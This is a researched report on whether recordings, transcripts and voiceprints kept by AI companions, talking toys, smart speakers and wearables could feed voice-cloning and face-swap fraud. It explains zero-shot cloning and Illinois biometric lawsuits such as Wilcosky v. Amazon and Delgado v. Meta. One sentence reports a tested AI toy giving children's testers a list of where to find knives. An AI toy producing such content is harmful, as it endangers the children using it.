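# Voice and Face Data from AI Companions as Material for Cloning Fraud

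## How a companion's recordings could end up in a cloned voice or face

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a real person's voice. A face swap is a synthetic image or video that puts one person's face on another person's movements. Film dubbing and accessibility software use these techniques, and criminals use them too. In a distress scam, a caller poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money immediately. A voice clone can make the caller sound like that relative.

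Cloning a person's voice or face requires a sample of it, and AI companions collect such samples in normal use. An AI companion is a consumer product that holds open-ended conversations with its user and keeps data about that user. When an adult talks to an app or a child talks to a plush toy, the speech often goes to a company's servers. Current cloning systems need only a few seconds of speech, so companies that sell companions may hold material that a fraudster could use. This does not mean that fraudsters obtain it, or that they would try to when the same voice is available in a public video.

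### Which products count

California and New York define companion chatbots differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's law of the same year also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or send messages unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader because it omits these features.

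The term "companion" here covers chat apps with a voice function, talking toys, wearable recorders and smart speakers, because the microphone matters more for fraud than the user's attachment to the product.

TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026) cites an estimate from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that about 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025. These toys can collect voice recordings, transcripts, and the names and routines that children mention as they play. Some also have cameras or face recognition.

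Wearable recorders only loosely count as companions, since some of them mostly listen. *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026) describes one example, the Bee Frontier, an Amazon band that attaches to the wrist or clothing and transcribes the wearer's day. Such a device can also pick up the voices of relatives and colleagues who never bought it.

Smart speakers are the other borderline case. California's law excludes a stand-alone voice assistant if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor produces output likely to stir the user's emotions. This section still covers smart speakers because they pick up the same kind of speech as companions do, in the same rooms.

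A product can also be called a companion without being one. Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* describes the company's AI Companion as a productivity assistant that summarizes meetings and drafts emails. California's exclusion for business and productivity bots would probably cover it. The product turns up in searches about companions and voice data because two people sued Zoom in September 2026. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) reports their allegation that the product compares numerical profiles of people's voices to tell speakers apart, without the consent that Illinois law requires. The allegation concerns office software, so it is weak evidence of what a talking toy keeps.

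### One sentence, from the kitchen to the server

Suppose a woman tells her Amazon Echo speaker, "Alexa, remind me to call my sister on Sunday." Amazon publishes enough about Echo speakers for us to trace part of what happens to her words.

Before the user speaks, software in an Alexa speaker is already checking incoming sound for the wake word, "Alexa". When it detects the word, the speaker lights up or plays a tone and starts recording and streaming audio to Amazon's cloud. Sometimes the software mistakes another sound for the wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls this a "false wake", and the resulting audio can join the recordings linked to the owner's account. Since March 28, 2025, Alexa devices have sent all their recordings to the cloud for processing, as Reid (2025) explains in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*.

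The server can store the sentence as a recording and as a text transcript. If she has opted in to a voice profile, Amazon also has a voiceprint, a numerical description of her voice that software can use to recognize her. The technology site GearBrain quotes Amazon as saying that it uses recordings to build an "acoustic model" of the customer's voice, which it stores in the cloud. One use of the profile, according to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, is to let only recognized members of the household place orders, so it can serve as a basic login.

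A fraudster would value these forms differently. A cloning system normally takes the recording as its input. The transcript contains no sound, so nobody can clone a voice from it, but a caller could learn from it that this woman has a sister and expects to speak to her on Sunday. The voiceprint is a list of numbers that nobody can play back.

A company can hold recordings, transcripts or voiceprints without holding the other two. Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* describes a "Don't save" setting that deletes recordings but keeps transcripts until they have been inactive for 30 days. *BIPA AI Class Action*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy & Loevy, notes that some transcription software never makes a voiceprint. Recordings kept without voiceprints matter more for fraud, because a company that stores years of them may fall outside a law on voiceprints while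 holding the better material for cloning. The point at which such a law starts to apply is in dispute. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* discusses *Delgado v. Meta*, a case about voice data that could identify people, in which a federal court refused to rule for Meta before trial.

Somebody would have to make the voice clone after these stages, from a copy of the recording, probably on a different machine.

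### How a system imitates a voice from a short sample

Older voice synthesis systems needed hours of speech from one speaker and had to be retrained for each new voice. Current systems don't need hours of speech, and they can imitate a speaker who was not in their training data without being retrained. Engineers call this method "zero-shot".

A system can clone a stranger's voice from a clip because of how developers trained it beforehand. In *Confucius4-TTS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on roughly 500,000 hours of speech in 14 languages, sorted by speaker. Each training example paired two different utterances by the same person. The system received the sound of one utterance and the text of the other, and had to predict how the other would sound. To do this well across a great many speakers, it had to learn a general method for carrying a voice from a sample over to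 new words, which it can then apply to a stranger's clip.

The system has two main parts, an encoder and a generator. The encoder converts the clip into a sequence of measurements, one set for each short slice of sound, and then combines them into a single list of numbers called a speaker vector. The list has the same length whether the clip lasts three seconds or a minute. The encoder is trained to keep what stays constant whatever the person says, mainly the timbre of the voice, and to drop the words.

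The generator receives the speaker vector and a new text. It produces a series of codes, each standing for a small piece of speech, and it predicts each code from the text, the vector and the codes so far:

*p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *e*, *y₁*, …, *yᵢ₋₁*)

Here *x* is the text and *yᵢ* is the next code. The speech takes its content from the text and its resemblance to a particular speaker from the vector. In Wang and colleagues' design, another model then turns the codes into a detailed picture of the sound, using the original clip again for its acoustic character, and a last component converts the picture into audio. The system's parameters stay fixed throughout, so no retraining is needed.

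The voice sample this design needs can be very short. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) puts the usual clip at 3 to 10 seconds, and in tests for *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the likeness stopped improving at about four seconds. The woman's request to Alexa is already near that length. Children's voices can be cloned too. The paper on children's ASR describes cloning 80 child voices from a collection of stories told by 7- to 12-year-olds, to make training data for speech recognition. Wang and colleagues' system needs no transcript of the clip and can produce speech in a language not spoken in it.

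A voiceprint can be enough to clone a voice, even though it is a list of numbers that nobody can play back. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts either a recording or a speaker vector of 192 numbers. The recording conveys the speaker's rhythm and intonation and the acoustics of the room, while the vector is a much more compressed summary, yet the vector gave the closer likeness in the report's tests.

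Not every stolen voiceprint would be usable, because a generator can only use vectors from the encoder it was trained with, and a companion company's recognition software will normally encode voices differently. A thief would need a way to convert one format to the other. But the two technologies are closely related. One of the inputs in the system of Wang and colleagues comes from a model built to verify speakers, which is also what voiceprints are used for. A leaked voiceprint therefore looks less dangerous than a leaked recording, but still poses some risk.

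Both groups of developers published their systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developers' control. Clark and colleagues' system runs in real time on a phone or laptop. A commercial cloning service can at least try to confirm that the person whose voice is copied has agreed, but nobody can enforce a consent check on a model that runs on a stranger's own computer.

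### Face swaps

Face swapping works in much the same way. An encoder reduces a photograph to a list of numbers that captures what makes the face recognizable. Other software takes the head position, expression and lighting from each frame of a video of a second person. A generator then draws the first person's face with the second person's movements and blends it into each frame. Early systems needed many images of both people and had to be trained again for each pair, but many later ones work from a single photograph of the first person.

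Face data is also stored in forms that correspond to those of voice data. An image from a toy's camera corresponds to a recording, and a face scan, a set of measurements that software can use to recognize a person, corresponds to a voiceprint. The main difference is in how available the data is. Every companion with a voice function must take in speech to work, whereas only some have a camera, and many people's faces are already on public web pages.

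### The five links between a companion and a fraud

For companion data to feed a fraud, five things must all be true of the same person's voice or face.

| Link | What has to be true | Where evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | The product takes in the user's voice or face | Privacy policies, product inspections, court records |
| Storage | The company keeps the recording or image | Retention settings, regulators' findings, leaks |
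| Access | A criminal obtains a copy | Breach reports, security research, prosecutions |
| Clone | The copy is good enough to imitate the person | Experiments with cloning systems |
| Deception | The clone convinces a person or passes a login system | Listening tests, tests of voice login, reported frauds, complaint counts |

The probability that all five links hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links holding. For illustration, if each were one half, the product would be about 3 percent. Strong evidence for one link therefore cannot make up for a gap at another. But customers of the same company share a server, so a single theft can give criminals access to all their recordings at once. A risk that is small for the average user could still produce a rare, very large combined loss.

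Evidence of capture is the easiest to find, but it is often rather weak. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) compares the privacy policies of companion apps. The policies of MaoXiang, FLAI and Character.ai mention voice data, but those of Kajiwoto, Nomi.ai and Rubii do not. An app may collect speech even if its policy omits it, and a mention alone does not show how much the app collects. Inspecting what a product transmits gives better evidence. In the same comparison, the policies of MaoXiang and Character.ai also mention phone numbers, which matter because a voice is of little use in a distress scam unless the caller knows whose it is and whom to ring.

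*Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on listening gadgets, reports that some newer wearables can listen continuously and extract the meaning of speech while discarding the sound. People nearby may still object to such a device, but it leaves no recording to steal.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all of one maker's active companion robots. This shows that the conversations were exposed, but not that a criminal took any of them. Stored conversations may also be text without audio.

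Experiments can test whether a clone is usable, but their results apply to companions only to the extent that the recordings they use resemble a companion's. A voice is easier to clone from speech read into a good microphone than from a child shouting at a toy across a room with the television on.

Evidence about deception comes from both laboratory tests and actual crimes, and each lacks something the other provides. Researchers running a listening test know where the voice came from, but their listeners are calm and have no money at stake. Victims of reported frauds experience real fear and loss, but they usually cannot tell whether the voice was a clone or a good human mimic, or where the sample came from. Complaint counts can therefore suggest how often such calls succeed, but not the source of the voices. To establish all five links, an investigator would have to trace one person's recording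 from a companion company's server to the call that used it.

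## What Illinois lawsuits show about voiceprints

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose what it does with people's voices, so court records are some of the better evidence on capture, the first link. The most relevant suits rest on the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, which requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it takes a voiceprint or a face scan. People in Illinois have used it to sue the makers of voice assistants, messaging apps and meeting software. We can learn a fair amount from these cases about how companies collect voices, but very little about fraud, partly because a plaintiff can win without showing any loss.

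### What the statute covers

BIPA applies to "biometric identifiers", which it lists as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, writing samples and physical descriptions such as hair color. It does not define "voiceprint" or mention recordings, and much of the litigation comes from these omissions. BIPA also covers "biometric information", which is any information derived from an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company stores it.

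The legislature wrote in its findings that people can change a stolen social security number but not their biology, so a person whose biometrics leak "is at heightened risk for identity theft". Its examples were finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. It seems to have worried in 2008 that a thief would use a stolen measurement to pass as somebody else at a checkout. Imitating a voice on the telephone is a different crime that requires different material.

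The Act imposes five duties. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary talking toy that recognizes each child by voice.

| Duty | What the toy's maker would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Retention policy | Publish a schedule for destroying voiceprints when the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the child's last interaction, whichever comes first, and follow it |
| Notice and consent | Tell a parent in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release, all before taking the voiceprint |
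| Ban on sale | Never sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the voiceprint |
| Limits on disclosure | Give the voiceprint to nobody without consent, except to complete a financial transaction the parent asked for or to obey a law, warrant or subpoena |
| Duty of care | Protect the voiceprint to the reasonable standard of its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive data such as account numbers |

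An electronic signature counts as a written release, so tapping "agree" in an app can be enough if the text above the button gave the required information. The deletion rule is weaker for products people use every day, because its three-year limit runs from the last interaction. If a child talks to a toy each evening, the three years restart each time, and the company can keep the voiceprint for as long as its original purpose lasts.

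BIPA does not apply to state and local government agencies, contractors working for them, or financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which has its own privacy rules.

### Damages without an injury

Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A plaintiff who wins may recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater, plus attorneys' fees.

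In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court decided what "aggrieved" means in the Act. An amusement park had taken a teenager's thumbprint for a season pass. The court held that a violation of a person's rights under the Act is enough to make that person "aggrieved", so the plaintiff did not have to show that anyone had misused the print or that the family had lost money. The court reasoned that people cannot replace their biometrics, so losing control of them is itself the harm the legislature wanted to prevent, and a law that made plaintiffs wait for a theft would help them too late.

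Rosenbach makes BIPA a strong privacy law, but it also makes BIPA cases poor evidence of harm. The sum at stake depends on how many people a company enrolled and on the damages set by statute, so a case can be worth billions of dollars even if nobody's data was misused.

For a while the sums could grow even faster. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* recounts that the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that a new claim arises each time a company scans or transmits a person's biometric data. A worker who clocked in and out with a fingerprint on 250 days a year would have been scanned 500 times, and at $1,000 per scan could have claimed $500,000 for that year. A company whose voice assistant checked every command against a stored voiceprint would have accumulated violations at a similar rate or faster.

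The legislature changed this in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of the consent rule, and the person can recover at most once for it. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

On April 1, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit also covers suits filed before August 2024 (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The court classed the amendment as a "procedural" change to remedies, not a "substantive" one (Bloomberg Government, *Illinois' Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive*, 2026). According to the summary in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*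 (2026), the amendment changed only the damages available, not the standards of liability. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not the state's own courts, which have the last word on Illinois law and could still disagree.

The amendment does not mention the retention, sale and security rules, and someone who proved both unlawful collection and unlawful disclosure might recover for each. "One award per person" is therefore a convenient but slightly oversimplified summary of the current rule.

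### Wilcosky v. Amazon

Of the cases that have got this far, the one about Amazon's Alexa is the closest to AI companions. Its main public record is the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), published with some passages redacted at Amazon's request.

The suit is about Voice ID, the opt-in voice profile that Amazon has offered since October 2017. On the setup screen in the Alexa app, Amazon tells users that Voice ID "enables Alexa to learn your voice". At the bottom of the screen, Amazon asks them to agree to the terms of use and to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". Users then read several phrases aloud, and the software learns to recognize their voices. One of the three named plaintiffs spoke ten phrases, and the other two spoke four each.

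Amazon's two main defenses are that Voice ID does not make voiceprints and that users consented in writing when they accepted the on-screen text. Its scientists testified on the first point, but their explanation is redacted from the public version of the opinion. The plaintiffs reply that none of the prompts contained the words "voiceprint", "biometric identifier" or "biometric information", so users never received the notice that BIPA requires.

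Amazon commissioned a survey to support its consent defense. About 87 percent of the participants who saw Amazon's disclosures believed that the company was collecting a biometric voiceprint. This result fits poorly with the claim that no voiceprint exists, although a defendant may argue in the alternative. The plaintiffs objected that the survey measured what individuals understood, when the legal test is what a reasonable person would understand from the words.

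On November 6, 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama certified a class of people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 27, 2014. The case can now go forward for all of them together, but he has not decided who is right. Since every user in Illinois saw materially the same text, he found that the questions about voiceprints and consent could each be answered once for the whole class. He rejected one of the named plaintiffs, Michael Gunderson, as a representative because Gunderson had enrolled in Voice ID after suing over it and would have difficulty claiming he didn't know what it did.

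Amazon admitted that about 1.18 million Alexa users had enrolled in Voice ID and had an Illinois billing address at some point between October 2017 and June 2023. This is a good estimate of the class but not an exact count, because BIPA does not apply outside Illinois and, as Amazon pointed out, people use Alexa on phones away from their billing address. The judge accepted Amazon's location records as good enough for this stage.

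At one award per person, damages for the class of 1.18 million people would total $1.18 billion if a jury found Amazon negligent ($1,000 each) or $5.9 billion if it found Amazon reckless ($5,000 each).

The actual figure could be above or below that range. BIPA damages are discretionary, so a court can award less than the full amount. Before Clay, the plaintiffs counted two violations per person for enrollment, plus a few more for later events that affected the whole class at once. Clay probably removes most of those extra violations, because they involve the same voice and apparently the same method. But the plaintiffs also accuse Amazon of profiting from voiceprints and disclosing them, and those claims could add awards. Amazon says its policy is not to share or sell Voice ID information. The plaintiffs say they will show that Amazon exchanged data with outside developers of Alexa add-on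 programs.

No judge or jury has found Amazon liable in this case. According to the running timeline in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), a mediation in February 2026 produced no settlement, and in March the Seventh Circuit declined to hear Amazon's appeal against the class. The parties scheduled a second mediation for October 29, 2026, and were due to report to the court on settlement by November 5. The outcome of that mediation is unknown.

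The opinion also recounts testimony from another named plaintiff, Jason Stebbins, that bears more directly on cloning than the legal argument does. Stebbins said he had not wanted Alexa to learn his voice and would never have asked it to. Amazon then confronted him with a recording of himself saying, "Alexa I want to teach you my voice," and he admitted having said it. Amazon used the recording to attack his credibility, but it also shows that the company held audio of a named customer speaking an eight-word sentence, separate from anything Voice ID had computed. The sentence lasts perhaps two or three seconds, around the shortest clip that current cloning systems use. The recording does not show how long Amazon normally keeps speech, since a company facing a lawsuit has to preserve evidence.

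Apple's Siri is in the same position as Alexa. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Cook County judge certified a BIPA class of Siri users.

### Delgado v. Meta

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta in August 2023 for taking her voiceprint. She had used Facebook's Messenger app to dictate texts, send voice messages and make calls, but unlike the Alexa users, she had not enrolled in anything. Her case raises the question, mostly absent from Wilcosky, of whether BIPA can apply to ordinary recordings that a company has stored without any step resembling enrollment.

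Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California first held that Illinois law applied. Under California law, she wrote in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Illinois would suffer "a complete negation of its biometric privacy protections". Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) then let only two claims proceed: that Meta had no public retention policy for voiceprints, and that it took them without notice and consent.

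The claims that failed are more relevant to fraud. Oberly's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision* reports that the judge dismissed the claims that Meta profited from the data and that it failed to secure it. Delgado had cited past cyberattacks on Meta, but these were not enough to sustain the security claim. That claim was the closest to theft, and it ended before anyone gathered evidence on it. Delgado chose not to amend her complaint.

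Delgado and Meta next disagreed over what Meta had to disclose. Delgado wanted to know what Meta was able to do with recordings, but Meta answered only about technology that it had "set up" to analyze the voices of Illinois users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025) also sets out Meta's view that a recording is a voiceprint if the company could use the recording itself to identify someone. In Meta's view, the recording is not a voiceprint, and BIPA does not apply, if the company would first have to create other data from it and identify the person from that data.

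Speaker recognition software normally works by turning a recording into new data, a list of numbers that represents the voice, so on Meta's reading hardly any recording would ever qualify. On the opposite reading, nearly every recording might qualify if the company that holds it also has the software. Illston left the legal question for later, but she ordered Meta to describe its capabilities, not just what it had set up.

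She relied on *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook's software computed a "face signature" from them. He sued under BIPA and lost because the evidence showed that a face signature could not identify anyone. The Ninth Circuit approved the reasoning of an earlier Illinois ruling in a case against Apple, which held that the Act covers face scans that can identify someone, even if the company never uses them that way. Meta won *Zellmer* under this test, which Delgado now uses against the company.

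Meta asked for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. It argued that it had never created any output that captured what is unique about a user's voice, and that any such output would have been "functionally anonymous," according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of judgment against US case over voiceprints* (2026). MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that Illston refused the request in May 2026 and unsealed her decision in June.

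Barnes & Thornburg quote the judge's main reasoning, that the case depends on whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, even if it never did. Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that match data by probability, and the judge found this enough for a trial. She rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrollment, but expressly declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint.

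This means that a jury could reasonably conclude from the evidence so far that Meta took voiceprints, but could equally find for Meta. The court has not decided the question itself. Meta asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and the judge refused. *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (MLex, 2026) reports the judge's explanation that Zellmer had "already provided the controlling legal standard". Unless the parties settle, the next step is probably a trial about what Meta's systems can do.

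### Where the protection stops

In September 2026 Meta won a case with very similar facts. A Messenger user in California accused Meta of taking his voiceprint, but he had no claim under BIPA. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that he relied on an anti-hacking law instead. The judge dismissed the suit because the man had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he signed up for his account, as Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* explains. Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, reports that the BIPA case against the company continues.

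The two results are consistent. A broad permission in the terms of service was enough to defeat the anti-hacking claim, but BIPA requires much more. The company must state in writing that it is collecting a biometric identifier, why, and for how long, and then obtain a release. Nearly every app has terms of service, so companion users outside Illinois who bring an anti-hacking claim would probably face the same defense.

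BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, exempts financial institutions. In May 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for Amazon and Pindrop, a company that checks callers' identities by voice, holding that the exemption covers voice checks that other companies carry out for those institutions. Biometric Update's *Amazon can't block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed* reports that the trial judge had earlier also found the case beyond BIPA's scope because no voiceprints were stored in Illinois. The same judge refused to stop a parallel suit in an Illinois state court, where the rules on who may sue are different, so the dispute has not ended there.

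The exemption doesn't cover toy makers or companion apps. But a good enough imitation can open an account secured by a voiceprint. The 2008 findings were mainly about biometrics in financial transactions, yet under the Third Circuit's reading, BIPA now applies little to this use, one of the most sensitive examples.

### The suits over training

In May 2026, plaintiffs in Illinois brought a different kind of BIPA case. They sued ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, and eight other companies for allegedly training AI models on people's voices without consent. The law firm BLB&G (2026) says the recent suits against Meta, Google and NVIDIA concern voiceprints taken from public audio. No court has yet tested these allegations.

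Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) cites Amazon's wording about two speaker-recognition services it sells to other businesses, Amazon Connect Voice ID and a search tool in its Chime software. According to the complaint, Amazon uses the word "voiceprint" in its documentation for these services, and its terms name BIPA as a law that customers must comply with. The point is effective because Amazon denies making voiceprints in its consumer product, though that product may work differently. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) concerns three speech models that Meta released in 2023, Voicebox, MMS and SeamlessM4T, and stresses that Meta had already faced several biometric suits by then.

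The legal theory could apply to the use of cloning systems as well as their training, because a zero-shot system computes speaker vectors in both cases. If a court decided that a speaker vector is a voiceprint, anyone who cloned an Illinois resident's voice would be capturing a voiceprint and would need that person's written release. A commercial cloning service would then have a legal duty to run something like a consent check. BIPA covers individuals as well as companies, so in principle fraudsters would need a release too, but a fraudster already hiding from the police has little reason to fear a civil suit.

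These suits also weaken the case that AI companions are an important source of cloning material. If the plaintiffs are right, companies found all the speech they needed in public audio, and a criminal who wants a particular person's voice can often look there too.

### A law about voiceprints and a crime that uses recordings

BIPA protects voiceprints, but a cloner normally needs a recording. In its motion to dismiss an earlier Alexa suit, quoted in Biometric Update's *Plaintiffs in Amazon voice biometric data privacy suit push back*, Amazon argued that "voice recordings and transcripts are not 'voiceprints'". If that is right, a companion company could keep ten years of recordings and still comply with BIPA, as long as it deleted every voiceprint on time.

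The mismatch is even clearer for faces, because the statute protects face scans but explicitly excludes photographs, which are the usual input for a face swap.

Delgado narrows the gap for some companies. If a jury accepts that Meta could identify people from their recordings, companies in a similar position would need to get consent before collecting such recordings and publish a schedule for deleting them. Companion apps fit this reasoning rather well because they usually tie each conversation to an account with a name, an email address and sometimes a phone number, and account links were part of the evidence that persuaded the judge. A scammer needs the same links to use a voice, so the recordings that Delgado is most likely to bring under BIPA are also the most dangerous to lose.

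Even so, I would not count on the decision to close the gap. It comes from one trial judge in California, and courts in Illinois do not have to follow it. It also makes the need for consent depend on what the company can do with the recordings, even though the danger depends on what a thief can do with them. If two toy makers store identical recordings of children, the one that owns speaker recognition software may well need consent under Delgado, while a small firm without it may not. Yet a thief could clone a child's voice equally well from either collection, and the small firm may also have weaker security.

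Other laws deal with recordings more directly. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* describes a class action alleging that Alexa devices secretly recorded private conversations not meant for them. The suit relies on wiretapping and consumer protection laws, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone made a voiceprint. The *Boylett v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) also concerns recordings, in this case the sound and video captured by Meta's AI glasses. A wiretapping claim is about whether the company was entitled to record, so it offers less to a user who knowingly talks to a companion every night but does not want the company to keep the audio.

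None of these cases has proved that a criminal cloned anyone's voice from a company's data. The claims in Wilcosky are about consent, profit and disclosure, and the public text of the class opinion does not discuss cloning. The remaining claims in Delgado are about consent and a missing policy. The plaintiffs in the training suits could win all of them without identifying a fraudulent call. Because of Rosenbach, their lawyers don't need to look for one, so the lack of proven fraud in these cases is only weak evidence that such fraud does not happen.

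Under BIPA, a victim who could trace a fraud back to a company could recover actual damages if they exceeded the statute's fixed sums. But in a typical distress scam, the caller imitates one person's voice to get money from another. If a company unlawfully took a grandson's voiceprint, he has a claim but may have lost nothing. His grandmother, who sent the money, would have to persuade a court that the violation of his rights had aggrieved her.

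## What inspections, leaks and sales reveal about stored voices and faces

The Illinois suits are mostly about what companies compute from a voice, and provide much less evidence of how many recordings a company keeps and for how long. Privacy policies and product tests provide some, but the best evidence tends to come when a company leaks its data or tries to sell it, because somebody then has to list what it held.

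### Stated retention periods

Meta is unusually specific about how long it keeps voice recordings from its camera glasses. According to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta by default stores recordings and transcripts of what wearers say to the glasses for up to one year to improve its products. The recordings include background sound, so they may also capture the voices of people nearby. If Meta's software detects that a recording started by mistake, the company deletes it within 90 days of detection. Accidental recordings that the software misses are kept for up to a year, like any others. Wearers can delete recordings sooner in the app. The notice doesn't specify how long Meta keeps the glasses' photos and videos, which often show other people's faces.

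Meta's staff listen to some of the recordings to check how well the glasses understood a request. Meta changes the pitch of the voice first, which makes it harder for a reviewer to recognize or copy the speaker. But the company presumably keeps the unaltered sound too, since it also uses recordings to train speech technology.

The policy of Character.AI, an app in which users chat with invented characters, is less specific. ConductAtlas' *Voice Data Collection* quotes a clause from the May 2026 version, under which the company collects "recordings of your voice, if you chose to use certain voice features". The clause gives no retention period. Character.AI revised the policy on July 1, and an automated assessment dated a week later (Terms.Law, 2026) still listed voice recordings among the data collected, along with images and videos that users post.

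In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the maker of Miko 3, a small talking robot for children, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal write that the company's policy lets it keep a user's biometrics until three years after the toy was last used. BIPA sets the same outer limit, and both periods restart with each use. Miko's chief executive says the company does not store children's voice recordings. If so, the three-year period probably matters most for faces. The company told NPR for *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that face recognition on the Miko 3 is entirely optional.

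Some makers of wearable recorders say they don't keep audio. When Amazon bought Bee, the wristband maker, in July 2025, TechCrunch reported that Bee's policy was not to save audio. Bee did keep the information its software had gathered about the wearer. Amazon has since released new Bee hardware, and the policy may have changed.

| Product | What the company says it keeps | Stated period |
| --- | --- | --- |
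| Meta AI glasses | Voice recordings and transcripts, by default | Up to one year; recognized accidental recordings go within 90 days |
| Character.AI (chat app) | Voice recordings, if the user chooses certain voice features | None in the clause on voice |
| Miko 3 (toy robot) | Biometric data, but no children's voice recordings | Up to three years after last use |
| Bee (wristband, 2025 policy) | Information drawn from conversations, but no audio | Audio not saved |

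The differences come mostly from companies' choices rather than engineering limits. On Ray-Ban Stories, an older model of Meta's glasses, wearers can turn off the storage of recordings. Meta then deletes each one immediately after processing it, and the voice controls still work. Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* explains that the company deletes the audio of a message dictated to its general assistant once it has turned the speech into text, and keeps the text. A product can therefore respond to speech without keeping the audio afterward. Meta says it keeps recordings to improve its products, which benefits people with less common accents, for example, but also leaves a year of clonable speech on a server.

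All of these periods are promises that customers cannot check. The senators asked Miko how it removes a child's data from backups, logs and the systems of outside companies when a parent requests deletion. A company can delete a recording from its main database on schedule and still have a copy in one of those places.

### What testers can see from outside

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, tested the Miko 3 and two talking plush toys, Grem and Bondu. Its researchers talked to the toys through accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13 and read the makers' privacy policies. They concluded that the toys collect voice recordings, transcripts and behavioral data, and that some listen all the time, picking up family conversations in the background. Some makers share data with outside companies for transcription, advertising or model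 training, and parents often cannot delete everything. In the organization's poll, 42 percent of parents wanted such toys to save no data.

The finding that toys "collect" recordings and Miko's statement that it stores none of children's voices can both be true. A toy has to capture a child's speech to respond to it, and the company could then delete the audio. A researcher who talks to a toy in an office can't see whether the server keeps the recording. Whether it does matters most for fraud, because a criminal can only steal recordings the company kept.

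The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tested four AI toys in 2025 and seven in 2026, has the same difficulty. NYPIRG's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) warns that such toys can record a child's voice and scan faces. But the group's most striking results concern what a tester can hear. In the 2026 tests, a stuffed panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives in the house, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

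Monitoring a product's network traffic gives somewhat more direct evidence of what reaches the company's servers. In the best-known academic study of this kind, *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to popular smart speakers in the United States and Britain and logged each time one activated without hearing its wake word. They found up to about one false activation an hour. On some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds, which is as long as the clips that current cloning systems normally use. Newer speakers may behave differently, but the study shows that a usable sample can reach a company without anyone addressing the device.

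Because devices normally encrypt what they send, traffic studies can show when a speaker transmitted data and how much, but not what the data contained or how long the company kept it. The senators faced this limit with the Miko robot, which contacted the company's servers very often, so they asked Miko for a decrypted sample session.

### Bondu and Miko

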